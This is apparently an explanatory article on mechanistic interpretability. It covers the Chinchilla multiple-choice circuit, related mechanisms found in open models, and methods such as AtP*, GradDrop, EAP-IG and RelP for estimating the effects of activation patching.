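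When the right answer was B, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect, so patching them made the right letter less likely. The team did not know why, but suspected that self-repair was distorting the results of patching one component at a time. Effects also varied widely between prompts. Over 1,024 prompts, L30 H26 (head 26 in layer 30) had a median effect of zero but a substantial effect on some.

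Later components may cancel a direct effect, so Lieberum and colleagues say the list should be filtered again by total effect. Given these irregularities, however, they decided against doing so and kept all 45.

One head, L24 H18, had a small direct effect but a very large total effect, because it acts mainly through other heads. Its logit attribution score was just high enough for it to be selected for patching. A head that acted only through other heads would have scored zero and would not have been patched.

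### What the heads attend to

To classify the 32 heads, the team looked at where each one attends from the final token. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, since a head can attend strongly to a token and still copy almost nothing from it. The heads fell into four rough groups:

- Correct letter heads attend to the label of the right option and raise that letter's logit. L40 H62, the head with the largest direct effect, is one of them.
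- Single letter heads mostly attend to one particular letter, whether or not it is right.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four labels.
- Amplification heads come late in the network and attend to the last few tokens. The team thinks that they strengthen information that is already there, but did not test this.

The boundaries between the groups are not sharp, and a few heads fit none of them. Most single letter heads behave much the same whichever answer is right, so they cannot solve the task alone, though several might solve it together. Most of the 13 MLPs are specialised too. They contribute strongly when one or two particular letters are right, and have little effect or even do harm when the answer is another letter.

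The correct letter heads attend to the labels. At "(B)", the model has not yet processed the text of option B, so the label cannot hold information about whether that text is correct. The model has therefore probably already selected an option by this point, and the correct letter heads only look up its letter. Because these heads do not attend to the option text, Lieberum and colleagues rejected another explanation for Chinchilla, that the model copies each letter forward into the text of its option, then attends to the right text and takes the letter from there.

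A head could still pick out the right label, because each label can hold information about the options before it. The head could exclude every label after the right answer, then select the remaining label with the most wrong answers before it. If C is right, the head would exclude D and select C, which has more wrong answers before it than A or B. L30 H45 may do something like this.

To find out what directs the correct letter heads' attention, the team used path patching from earlier components to these heads' queries and measured how their attention changed. L24 H18 had the most consistent effect. It attends to the last tokens of the correct option's text, as do L19 H51 and L26 H20, and the team named these three heads content gatherers. They sometimes divide their attention between two options, which may reflect uncertainty about the answer. Three more heads with strong effects attend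 mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt and may amplify the content gatherers' output. This is similar to GPT-2 small, where the S-inhibition heads direct the name mover heads' attention through their queries.

The correct letter heads also need information about which letter to promote once they attend to a label. To trace this information, the team took the residual stream at each label after successive layers and calculated what a correct letter head would add to the logits if it attended only to that label. The signal for the letter grew steadily with depth. Many MLPs contributed to it, mostly after layer 15, and different correct letter heads relied on different MLPs.

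### Does the model count the options?

Earlier circuit studies had mostly shown which components matter and how information flows between them. Lieberum and colleagues also wanted to know what the information was, so that they could predict how the heads would behave on other prompts. They guessed that the key at each label represents that label's place in the list ("second item") and that the query represents the right answer's place.

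They collected the keys at the four labels and the query at the final token from 1,024 prompts, and split each vector into the average, marked with a bar, and the deviation from it, marked with a prime. The score that determines a head's attention then has four parts:

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + q′ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k′

The first two parts are the same for every label, so they cannot favour one over another. The third would identify the right answer if the keys alone encoded it, but it did not. Only the last part, which combines the prompt-specific query with the label-specific key, depended on which answer was right.

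Next they used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the deviations varied most. Three of the 128 directions captured about 65% to 80% of the variance. On normal questions, the correct letter heads worked as well with only these three dimensions as with the full queries and keys. In this three-dimensional space, the keys of L40 H62 form four tight clusters, one for each label, at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries for each right answer point towards the matching cluster but are more spread out.

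Three dimensions is the expected number for a head that only has to tell four labels apart, because the centres of four clusters span at most three dimensions after their average is subtracted. The compression shows that the heads use little beyond these three dimensions to choose a label. It cannot show whether a cluster represents "second item" or "B", because in an ordinary question the second item is always B.

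To separate the two, the team changed the prompts:

| Change to the prompt | Result with three-dimensional queries and keys |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P | A third to a half of the loss recovered |
| Numbers 1 to 4 as labels | No apparent contribution from the correct letter heads |

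The result for random letters suggests that the heads use both an item's place in the list and the particular letters A to D. With unfamiliar labels, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as with A to D but were shorter. The shorter length matters because attention depends exponentially on the scores. For example, if the right label scores 4 and the other three score 0, the right label gets 95% of the attention among the four. Halving the lengths of both the query and the keys reduces the right label's score to 1 and its share to 48%.

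The result for numbers is harder to interpret. Chinchilla did poorly with numbered options even without patching, and the team had to reword the prompt because its tokenizer treats "(1)" as a single token. In a few cases they examined, the heads barely attended to the numbers, although the values there seemed intact, so the failure was probably in choosing where to attend.

The attention patches worked between questions of different lengths. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the keys encoded each label's absolute position in the prompt, such as "token 110".

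Lieberum and colleagues also tried to describe the correct letter heads as a short program, which finds the label whose item number matches that of the right answer and raises the logit of its letter. The description is only a first approximation, because the program would treat the labels A to D, random letters and numbers alike, but the heads do not. It also doesn't show what the heads would do with labels such as 1, 2, C and D. They concluded that a code-like description may be good enough for an overview of a circuit, but that a detailed account probably has to keep the linear algebra.

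### What remained unknown

The team found that logit attribution, attention patterns and patching all gave promising results on a 70-billion-parameter model, but described the results as "relatively noisy and at times contradictory".

Most of the circuit remained undiscovered. The team did not explain how the model condenses an option's text into its last token, or how the content gatherers identify the right option. The team speculated that the gatherers' queries might contain a compressed version of the question. It also treated each MLP layer as a single component, so the results do not show which neurons act or what each one does. Mostly the same heads and MLPs were used in the made-up task, so they are not specific to MMLU, but the team did not examine what they do in ordinary text.

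In a post announcing the work, also titled *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Nanda wrote that nothing had fundamentally broken at scale, apart from the engineering being painful, but that finding the circuit had been "a many month manual slog". Nanda guessed that the features would be about as messy in small models, and was mildly more optimistic about working on those because experiments run much faster. Studying one model is not enough to tell whether that guess is right. A commenter on the post raised a plausible reason for the mess that is unrelated to size. If the second option is nearly always B in the training data, training does not reward a model for distinguishing "look for B" from "look for the second option".

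### Do open models use the same mechanism?

Later studies of open models also find that attention heads select an option and that the model then produces its letter, though they do not clearly find the same heads. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) similarly describes the task as having two stages, in which the model decides on an answer and then binds it to a symbol.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* covers instruction-tuned versions of Olmo 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, as well as the small Qwen model. The experimenters asked the same question twice with the correct option in different positions, and patched the final token's hidden state one layer at a time. In Olmo, layer 24 of 32 determined which letter the model gave, and a single attention head in that layer produced the effect. A few heads in later layers then raised the letter's logit, and some raised particular letters more than others,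 much like Chinchilla's single letter heads. Olmo's MLPs raised all four letters about equally, whereas most of Chinchilla's 13 raised one or two more than the rest.

When the experimenters relabelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen still promoted A, B, C and D in their earlier layers, even though those letters were not in the prompt. Olmo switched to the right symbols only at layer 29, and Qwen at layer 23. One explanation in the study is that Olmo's layer 24 encodes the position of the right option and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that position.

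*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests this idea more directly. Suppose one prompt has the labels A to D and the second option is right, while another has the labels Q, Z, R and X and the third is right. The experimenter copies part of the residual stream from the second prompt into the first. The model should then answer "C", the third label in the first prompt, if that part represents a position, or "R" if it represents the symbol itself.

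The experimenters got the predicted answer in 91% of cases in Llama 3.1, 93% in Gemma 2 and 100% in Qwen 2.5, each at its best layer, using directions trained to isolate the position. Training might create a match that the model does not normally use, but copying the whole vector, which requires no trained directions, still gave 68%, 77% and 99%. These results are cleaner evidence for an "Nth item" representation than the Chinchilla study obtained. However, the multiple-choice dataset had only about 100 examples, and the test does not show which heads use the position to look up the letter.

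Of the groups of heads identified in Chinchilla, the content gatherers have the closest match in other models. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, examined 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that all of them had heads in the middle layers whose query at the final token best matches the key at the line break after the right option. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, one such head in Llama 3.1 8B selected the right option 64.0% of the time, while the model itself answered correctly only 39.2% of the time. Zeroing the outputs of all these heads reduced the model's accuracy to nearly chance.

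Tulchinskii and colleagues also tried the key at the label instead of the one at the line break, but it was almost useless for identifying the right answer in prompts without worked examples. This seems to conflict with the Chinchilla study, where the correct letter heads did pick out the right label without worked examples, although Tulchinskii and colleagues describe the results as consistent. With five examples in the prompt, the key at the label worked well for some heads, so more than one kind of head may select the answer.

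In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found similar heads while studying why a misleading passage can make a model abandon a correct answer. They patched every head and MLP in Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 4B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, which is feasible at these sizes. In each model, one or a few middle-layer heads accounted for most of the effect. These "decision heads" attend to the line break after an option and copy a representation of which option it is. Sun and colleagues consider them closer to content gatherers than to correct letter heads.

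These heads affect the answer mainly through where they attend. In one test, the misleading passages described the wrong answer without naming it. Restoring the output of Llama's main decision head to its value from the run without persuasion recovered 67% of the probability that the right answer had lost. Restoring only how the head divided its attention within the list of options recovered 62%. The same heads were among the strongest when a model changed its answer for a good reason, namely new evidence in the prompt.

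The open models may therefore not need a separate step to look up the label. The line break comes after both the letter and the text of an option, so a head that attends there could retrieve the choice and its letter together. Lieberum and colleagues had thought this arrangement natural but rejected it for Chinchilla. The persuasion experiments do not settle whether the open models use it, because the options always ran from A to D and the decision heads could be copying either a letter or a position in the list.

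*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) studies models newer than Chinchilla that answer questions about images. It identifies heads that attend strongly to the option labels and seem to copy them. The models were more accurate with sets of labels for which these heads favoured one label more decisively. This is a correlation, but it fits Chinchilla's weaker performance with unfamiliar labels.

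## When do gradient estimates miss important components, and what do AtP* and later methods repair?

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching's estimates with exhaustive patching in Pythia, a family of open research models from EleutherAI, to find important components that attribution patching scores too low. They found two common causes of these false negatives, saturated attention and effects that cancel, and their improved method, AtP\*, includes a correction for each. They estimate the effects of noising using gradients from the clean run.

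### Saturated attention

A head turns its attention scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum. If a patch changes only one key, the weight on that key's position is a sigmoid function of its score s, relative to the combined score of the other positions:

w = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

This curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Suppose the score is 6 on the clean prompt and the corrupted key lowers it to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, and multiplying it by the change of 8 predicts a drop of 0.02, which is about 45 times too small.

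Taking the gradient on the corrupted prompt would help in this case, because the slope at −2 is 0.105 and the predicted change is 0.84. But if the score moved from 6 to −6, the curve would be nearly flat at both ends, and either gradient would predict a change of 0.03 when the real change is 0.995.

In Pythia-12B, many of the worst false negatives were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights considerably, as this explanation predicts.

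The repair, which Kramár and colleagues call the QK fix, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what happens afterwards. For a query, the experimenter combines the corrupted query with the clean keys to get the patched weights w′. The estimate is then

Σₖ (w′ₖ − wₖ) × ∂L/∂wₖ

where the sum runs over the positions k that the query can attend to. In the first example, suppose that the metric rises by 2 for each unit of attention weight. Plain attribution patching puts the effect of the patch at −0.04. The corrected estimate is −1.76, which is exact if the rest of the model is linear.

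A key takes more work because every later position can attend to it, so the estimate has to add up the changes in attention from all those positions. If this is done naively for every key, the computation grows with the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square by using the fact that, under softmax, changing one key's score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to one another. The other weights can therefore be worked out from the patched key's new weight. For example, if three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a patch lowers the first to 0.2, the other two rise to 0.48 and 0.32.

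With this shortcut, correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

### Effects that cancel

The other failure occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and nearly the same size. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too large in magnitude, it becomes −0.9975, and the estimated total shrinks to 0.0025, which is 95% below the true value. If the estimate is instead 5% too small, the estimated total nearly doubles to 0.0975. This does less harm because it makes the experimenter more likely to patch the component.

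To break up the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues introduce GradDrop. The experimenter repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero. This removes every route that passes through the layer. The score for a component is

1/(L − 1) × Σ_ℓ |estimate with layer ℓ dropped|

averaged over prompt pairs. The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer always gives an estimate of zero.

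In the example, suppose that the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer of a 36-layer model such as Pythia-12B. Dropping that later layer leaves the direct effect, 1.00. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 34 leaves the estimate at 0.0025. The score is (1.00 + 34 × 0.0025)/35, or 0.031, which is 12 times the original estimate and much closer to the true 0.05. The correction weakens with depth, because the one informative estimate is averaged with more uninformative ones. With 80 layers, the score would be 0.015.

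GradDrop accounts for most of the compute in AtP\*. It adds L backward passes, or about half as many if the experimenter reuses intermediate results. For Pythia-12B, 36 backward passes take roughly as much compute as 72 forward passes, while the QK fix takes the equivalent of fewer than two.

Kramár and colleagues checked the explanation on the three neurons that GradDrop recovered most clearly, by dividing each one's direct effect by its total effect. A high ratio indicates that indirect effects cancel much of the direct one. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, while the median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The third had no direct effect, so perhaps two indirect routes cancelled each other. GradDrop can also reveal that kind of cancellation.

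GradDrop may also raise the scores of components affected by self-repair, because a dropped layer can be the one that compensates. These components have a small real total effect, so the low scores they get without GradDrop are accurate, and ordinary patching would miss them too.

### Verification and its cost

AtP\* only produces a ranking, which the experimenter must verify with real patches, starting from the top. The lower a false negative is ranked, the more patches it takes to find. For example, if the five most important components have estimated ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500, the experimenter finds the first four with four patches but needs 500 to find the fifth.

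Kramár and colleagues compare methods by the number of forward passes they need. For each K, they count the passes needed to compute the estimates and then verify components until the K with the largest real effects have all been found. They divide this count by that of an oracle, an imaginary method that already knows the right order and needs only K patches. They then combine the ratios into one score using a geometric mean weighted by 1/K, which gives finding the top ten components about as much influence as finding the next ninety. A perfect method would score 1.

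This measure depends only on the order of the estimates, so it doesn't assess whether their sizes are accurate. That matters if a researcher skips verification and treats the estimates as actual effects.

### A bound on what remains

No correction guarantees that every important component ranks near the top, so Kramár and colleagues offer a statistical test for the components the experimenter leaves unverified.

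The test uses real patches on random subsets of components. Each run includes any given component with a small probability, 1% or 3% in the reported experiments. For each component, the experimenter compares the mean effect m₁ of the subsets that contained it with the mean effect m₀ of those that did not. The difference estimates the component's own effect, and the same runs provide estimates for every component.

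To rule out an effect of size θ or more, the experimenter computes Welch's t statistic, which allows the two groups to have different variances:

t = (θ − |m₁ − m₀|) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations in the two groups, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of runs. Suppose the means are 0.50 and 0.48, and the denominator is 0.03. With many runs, the experimenter can be 99% confident that the component's effect is below about 0.09. The bound for the unverified remainder is the largest of its members' bounds, and more runs tighten it.

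In one example with a single prompt pair, the test fairly quickly detected the largest component missing from the top 1,024. In another, with many prompt pairs and no large omission, the bound kept falling with more runs. Testing across many pairs takes much less compute per pair, because each run can use a different pair.

The guarantee depends on effects being roughly additive. If a component interacts with others, the estimate is off by the subset probability times the sum of its interactions, which is one reason to keep the subsets small. The test also assumes roughly normal data. Kramár and colleagues inspected the data and found this generally true, but they suggest a bootstrap test as an alternative that avoids the assumption but takes more compute.

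### Searching without gradients

The random-subset estimate can also rank components by itself, and Kramár and colleagues used this method, subsampling, as a rival to attribution patching. They tested two others that group components:

- Blocks divides the components into fixed groups, patches each group as a whole, and then tests the members of the groups with the largest effects.
- Hierarchical puts groups inside larger groups and narrows the search in stages, splitting each group into three.

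If only one neuron had any effect, hierarchical search could find it among the 2.7 billion in Chinchilla with about 60 patches, three at each of 20 levels. But real models have many components with moderate effects, and a group can look unimportant because its members' effects cancel out. Both grouping methods also have to repeat the search for every prompt pair, while subsampling can spread its runs over many pairs.

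### The Pythia tests

The tests covered four Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. The components were individual neurons in one set of tests and the query, key, value and output of each attention head in the other. Each component was counted separately at each token position, and the metric was the negative log probability of the correct next token.

Checking the rankings required real patches on every component, so much of the evidence comes from single prompt pairs. In one pair, the model had to name the country Barcelona is in, and the corrupted prompt replaced Barcelona with Beijing. Another pair used an IOI sentence, and a third matched two unrelated passages of ordinary text. The tests also included a set of 120 pairs of IOI sentences and a set of 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an".

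Plain attribution patching needed less computation than any gradient-free method, and the QK fix improved it further on attention components. On single prompt pairs, GradDrop found some important components that both versions without it had ranked far down. GradDrop did not always save as much computation as it added upfront, so AtP\* can look worse than attribution patching with the QK fix alone when there are no such components to find. GradDrop helped less on larger sets of pairs, because near-perfect cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt pair and averaging over many pairs corrects for it.

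The false negatives were a small minority. When Kramár and colleagues required a method to find only 90% of the important components instead of all of them, most of the problems caused by false negatives disappeared. The advantage over the gradient-free methods was slightly smaller on the two unrelated passages but remained, so it does not depend on carefully matched prompts.

Their advice on which method to use depends on the component and the number of prompts:

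| Components | One prompt pair | Many prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention queries, keys, values and outputs | AtP\* | Attribution patching with the QK fix |
| Neurons | AtP\* | Plain attribution patching |
| Whole layers or windows of layers | Real patches, or blocks if there are too many | Real patches, or subsampling if there are too many |

For edges, they recommend keeping the QK fix and adding a similar one for MLPs. They recommend omitting GradDrop because effects that cancel at a node usually leave it along different edges, so scoring each edge separately already reveals them.

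On the IOI set in Pythia-12B, AtP\* matched the real ranking notably less well when the real effects came from denoising, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation. This should concern anyone who uses denoising, as causal tracing and the Chinchilla study both did.

Kramár and colleagues did not run AtP\* on Chinchilla 70B. They mention the model only as an example of why exhaustive patching is impractical, since it has 2.7 billion neurons. AtP\* would be practical at that size because GradDrop would add only 80 backward passes, but the Pythia results do not show how many important components AtP\* would miss in a model six times as large as the largest one tested.

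### EAP-IG: gradients from several points

The QK fix works because a person identified the function that saturates and replaced its slope with an exact calculation. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed a more general remedy for edges, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It takes the gradient at several points between the two prompts and averages the results. The score for an edge that carries the value e is

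(e_corr − e_clean) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇L(xₖ), where xₖ = x_corr + (k/m)(x_clean − x_corr)

The x values are the prompts' token embeddings, and k runs from 1 to m. When m = 1, the only point is the clean prompt, so the method reduces to ordinary edge attribution patching.

In the attention example, suppose m is 5 and the score moves evenly from −2 to 6 as the embeddings change. The five gradients are taken at scores of −0.4, 1.2, 2.8, 4.4 and 6, where the slopes are 0.240, 0.178, 0.054, 0.012 and 0.002. Their average is 0.097, and multiplying by 8 gives an estimated drop of 0.78. This is much closer to the real drop of 0.88 than the single clean gradient's estimate of 0.02.

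EAP-IG's running time grows with the number of steps. Hanna and colleagues used five, so it took about five times as long as edge attribution patching, regardless of the number of edges. They tested it on six tasks in GPT-2 small and repeated experiments on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. Its scores correlated better with the effects of real patches, and the resulting circuits were more faithful, but its errors were not consistently smaller.

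This mixed result makes sense because a real patch changes one value while the rest of the prompt stays clean, whereas EAP-IG changes the embeddings of all the differing tokens together. Its gradients therefore also reflect changes elsewhere in the model. Using more steps makes the average more precise but does not make it converge on the patch's effect. Computing that effect exactly would require moving each component's own value from clean to corrupted, with separate runs for every component. The intermediate inputs also mix the embeddings of different words, and both Nanda and Syed et al. had already suspected that such mixtures produce misleading gradients.

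Averaging also lets EAP-IG use KL divergence, whose gradient is zero on the clean prompt but usually not at the intermediate points.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the single backward pass and changes how the pass goes through the model's nonlinear parts. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted it from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The score for a component with value a is

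(a_corr − a_clean) · ρ

where the propagation coefficient ρ takes the place of the gradient. Computing ρ takes an ordinary backward pass in which some quantities count as constants:

- In normalisation, the scaling factor is constant. Nanda had suggested this change for the residual stream.
- In a neuron's activation function, the constant is the factor by which the function multiplies its input.
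- In the gated MLPs of Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which multiply two signals together, the rule halves the gradient.

GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, shows how the second rule can help. It multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose a patch changes x from −1 to 1. The output rises from −0.159 to 0.841, an increase of exactly 1. The slope at −1 is slightly negative, so attribution patching estimates a fall of 0.17. RelP replaces the slope with Φ(−1), which is 0.159, and estimates a rise of 0.32, which has the right sign but is still far too small.

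The rules for activation functions and gates are exact when a patch sets their inputs to zero. A patch normally puts in the value from another prompt, so how well the rules work is an empirical question. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names swapped. They patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and correlated the real effects with the two kinds of estimate. A correlation of 1 means that the estimates are perfectly proportional to the real effects. The models appear here in order of size:

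| Model | MLP: AtP | MLP: RelP | Attention: AtP | Attention: RelP | Residual stream: AtP | Residual stream: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
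| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The most striking difference was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, where attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 and RelP had 0.956. A few huge errors can bring a correlation close to zero even when the estimates for most MLPs are good. In GPT-2 small, where attribution patching had a correlation of 0.195, Nanda had found that its estimates were good for every MLP after the first.

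RelP gained least on attention outputs, where attribution patching was already accurate in most of the models. Kramár and colleagues' analysis of a toy model consisting only of normalisation suggests one reason. In that model, holding the scaling factor constant generally helps when the clean and corrupted vectors point more than 60 degrees apart, but often hurts when they are closer. Replacing one attention output usually turns the residual stream much less than replacing the whole stream can.

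RelP also does not fix the problem of saturated attention. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention, so the backward pass still uses the ordinary slope of the softmax. An existing rule treats the attention weights as constants, but it would block every route through queries and keys, giving them a score of zero. RelP and the QK fix address different problems, so a researcher could in principle use both.

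In a separate experiment on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, with much less computation. The circuits' components were features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations in terms of more interpretable directions. RelP's main practical drawback is that someone has to choose suitable rules for each model architecture.

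### Does the error grow with model size?

The residual-stream results suggest that gradient estimates become less accurate in larger models. Attribution patching's correlation with activation patching is between 0.67 and 0.75 in all six models with fewer than a billion parameters, but falls to 0.39 in Gemma2-2B and 0.23 in Qwen2-7B. RelP's correlation is higher in the smaller models but also falls in the two larger ones.

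The other two sites show no steady decline. Attribution patching had its best MLP result in Gemma2-2B, the second-largest model, and its worst in GPT-2 large. RelP's correlations for attention and MLP outputs stay above 0.9 in the first seven models, then drop to 0.569 and 0.622 in Qwen2-7B. RelP did well on Qwen2-0.5B, so the Qwen2 architecture alone does not explain the drop. But one 7-billion-parameter model on one task is not enough to tell whether size was the cause.

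In the AtP\* tests, which went up to 12 billion parameters, gradient estimates still ranked components more efficiently than the alternatives. Those tests patched neurons and parts of attention heads, whereas the correlations above are for the outputs of whole layers and the entire residual stream. Patching a larger component changes more at once, which leaves more room for error in a linear estimate. The case for an effect of model size is therefore reasonable for large components and weak for small ones.

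### Correcting the remaining error

In a Taylor expansion, the first term that attribution patching leaves out is

½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in the component's value and H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the metric. For the metric 2x + xy that illustrated attribution patching earlier, this term is 0.5, exactly the amount that the estimate missed. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, propose adding it to the estimate. They also divide its size by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 warns that the error may be as large as the estimate itself.

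A single correction can overshoot when the change is large. Splitting the patch into K smaller steps and correcting each one shrinks the bound on the remaining error in proportion to 1/K². On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

However, the calculation takes too much compute for its purpose. The term is different for each component, so each one needs its own additional backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes. A real patch takes one forward pass and has no error. Zhang and Wang show that their method takes less compute than applying integrated gradients to each component, but that baseline requires much more compute than real patching.

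They also argue that AtP\* is structurally incomplete because it handles only nonlinearity at the component itself, while most of the error comes from the rest of the network. In their experiments, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the neuron's curvature alone produced errors above 750%. This is good evidence against that correction, but AtP\* doesn't use it. Kramár and colleagues measure each neuron after its activation function, which removes the neuron's own curvature from the estimate. The QK fix is local, but GradDrop changes the gradient through every later layer.

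In October 2026, Zhang and Wang, now working with Minxing Zheng, used real patches instead of second derivatives in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026). They observe that the errors on a given prompt tend to have the same sign. Their method, GUIDED-AP, runs real patches on a small representative sample of components, finds the median error, and adds it to the estimates for all the unmeasured components. It uses the rest of the budget to verify the largest estimates.

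With 256 real patches per layer, this method reduced the mean error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same time on verification alone. The gains held in larger models, up to Qwen3-32B. But the method adds the same number to every estimate, which does not change their ranking, so it improves the sizes of the estimates more than it helps to find a particular missed component.

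A version for large sets of prompts is more promising on that point because it learns a separate correction for each component. Attribution patching tends to misestimate a given head's effect in the same way across prompts. Using real patches on a few calibration prompts, Zhang and colleagues reduced the error in estimates of heads' average effects on factual prompts by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They project that the calibration will save more compute than it uses within a few thousand prompts.

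### Ranking components without a corrupted prompt

All the methods so far need a corrupted prompt, and a different choice of corruption can produce a different ranking. In November 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, introduced Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which ranks components using paraphrases of the clean prompt. It works as follows:

1. Write 100 examples of the task, with five paraphrases of each.
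2. For every paraphrase, compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, and average over the five. (Attribution patching uses gradients with respect to activations.)
3. In each layer, collect the 100 averaged gradients for the attention heads and, separately, for the MLP. Use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of their squared size.
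4. Score each component by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights, and multiply by how consistently the layer's gradients point the same way across examples.

The idea is that paraphrases need the same computation for the task but differ in wording, so the directions their gradients share should reflect that computation.

The researchers tested SCA on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They patched the highest-ranked heads together and measured how much of the behaviour these heads accounted for. SCA roughly matched edge attribution patching and EAP-IG, and it did better than both on four of the six main tasks in GPT-2 small with ten or fewer heads patched. On IOI, all of its top ten heads belong to the published circuit, as do EAP-IG's. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients did little better than chance, so the decomposition evidently improves the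 ranking.

SCA removes the need for corrupted prompts only in the ranking step. The researchers still needed them to test the rankings, and the loss for a task such as IOI still compares the right answer with a chosen wrong one. SCA also does not estimate the effect of any particular patch, so it cannot replace AtP\* where the size of an effect matters. The researchers tested it on two models, neither with more than 162 million parameters. It uses a gradient for every weight on every example, which would mean about 7 trillion numbers for a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers say that models with billions of parameters will need a modified calculation.

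## Can the faithfulness of the GPT-2 small and Chinchilla circuits be compared?

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit reached 87% of GPT-2 small's performance, and Lieberum and colleagues reported that 45 components recovered most of Chinchilla's. These scores aren't on the same scale because they come from different experiments. Wang and colleagues replaced all the heads outside their 26-head circuit with averages, while Lieberum and colleagues left the rest of the model working normally.

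| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Preferring the right one of two names | Choosing the letter of the right option |
| Nodes covered | 26 of 144 heads, at particular tokens; no MLPs | 32 heads and 13 whole MLPs, out of 5,200 components, at the final token |
| Part of the circuit found | From detecting the repeated name to writing the answer | The last step, plus a preliminary account of what feeds it |
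| Intervention | Averages replace every head outside the circuit | Values from another question replace the 45 components |
| Metric | Average logit difference | Loss and accuracy |
| Result | 87% of the model's score | "Most" of the loss and accuracy |
| Completeness | Tested; failed under greedy search | No test |
| Minimality | Tested; every head had some effect | No test |

The baselines also differ. Replacing every head's output with its average over three-name prompts should leave GPT-2 small with little preference for either name, so the logit difference starts near zero. Chinchilla starts with the answer to a different question, and the inserted values have to override it. In this one respect, the Chinchilla test is harder.

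The Chinchilla results also cannot be converted into a logit difference. The loss depends on the whole vocabulary, so it changes if probability moves from the four letters to other tokens, and accuracy depends only on which letter ranks highest.

### Two routes to the same answer

A small example shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. Suppose a model does a task by two parallel routes. On one route, head A reads the prompt and passes a signal to head B, and on the other, head C does the same for head D. Every head outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and B and D copy whatever they receive.

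If the routes are joined by OR, the model gives the right answer (an output of 1) when either B or D is 1. If they are joined by AND, both must be 1. As described earlier, when heads are patched one at a time, noising finds all four under AND and none under OR, while denoising does the reverse.

An experimenter can use the same model to test a whole set of heads. To run a set alone, as in GPT-2 small, the experimenter uses the clean prompt and zeroes every other head. To insert a set, as in Chinchilla, the experimenter uses the corrupted prompt and gives the heads in the set their clean values.

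| Set | OR: run alone | OR: inserted | AND: run alone | AND: inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B and D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

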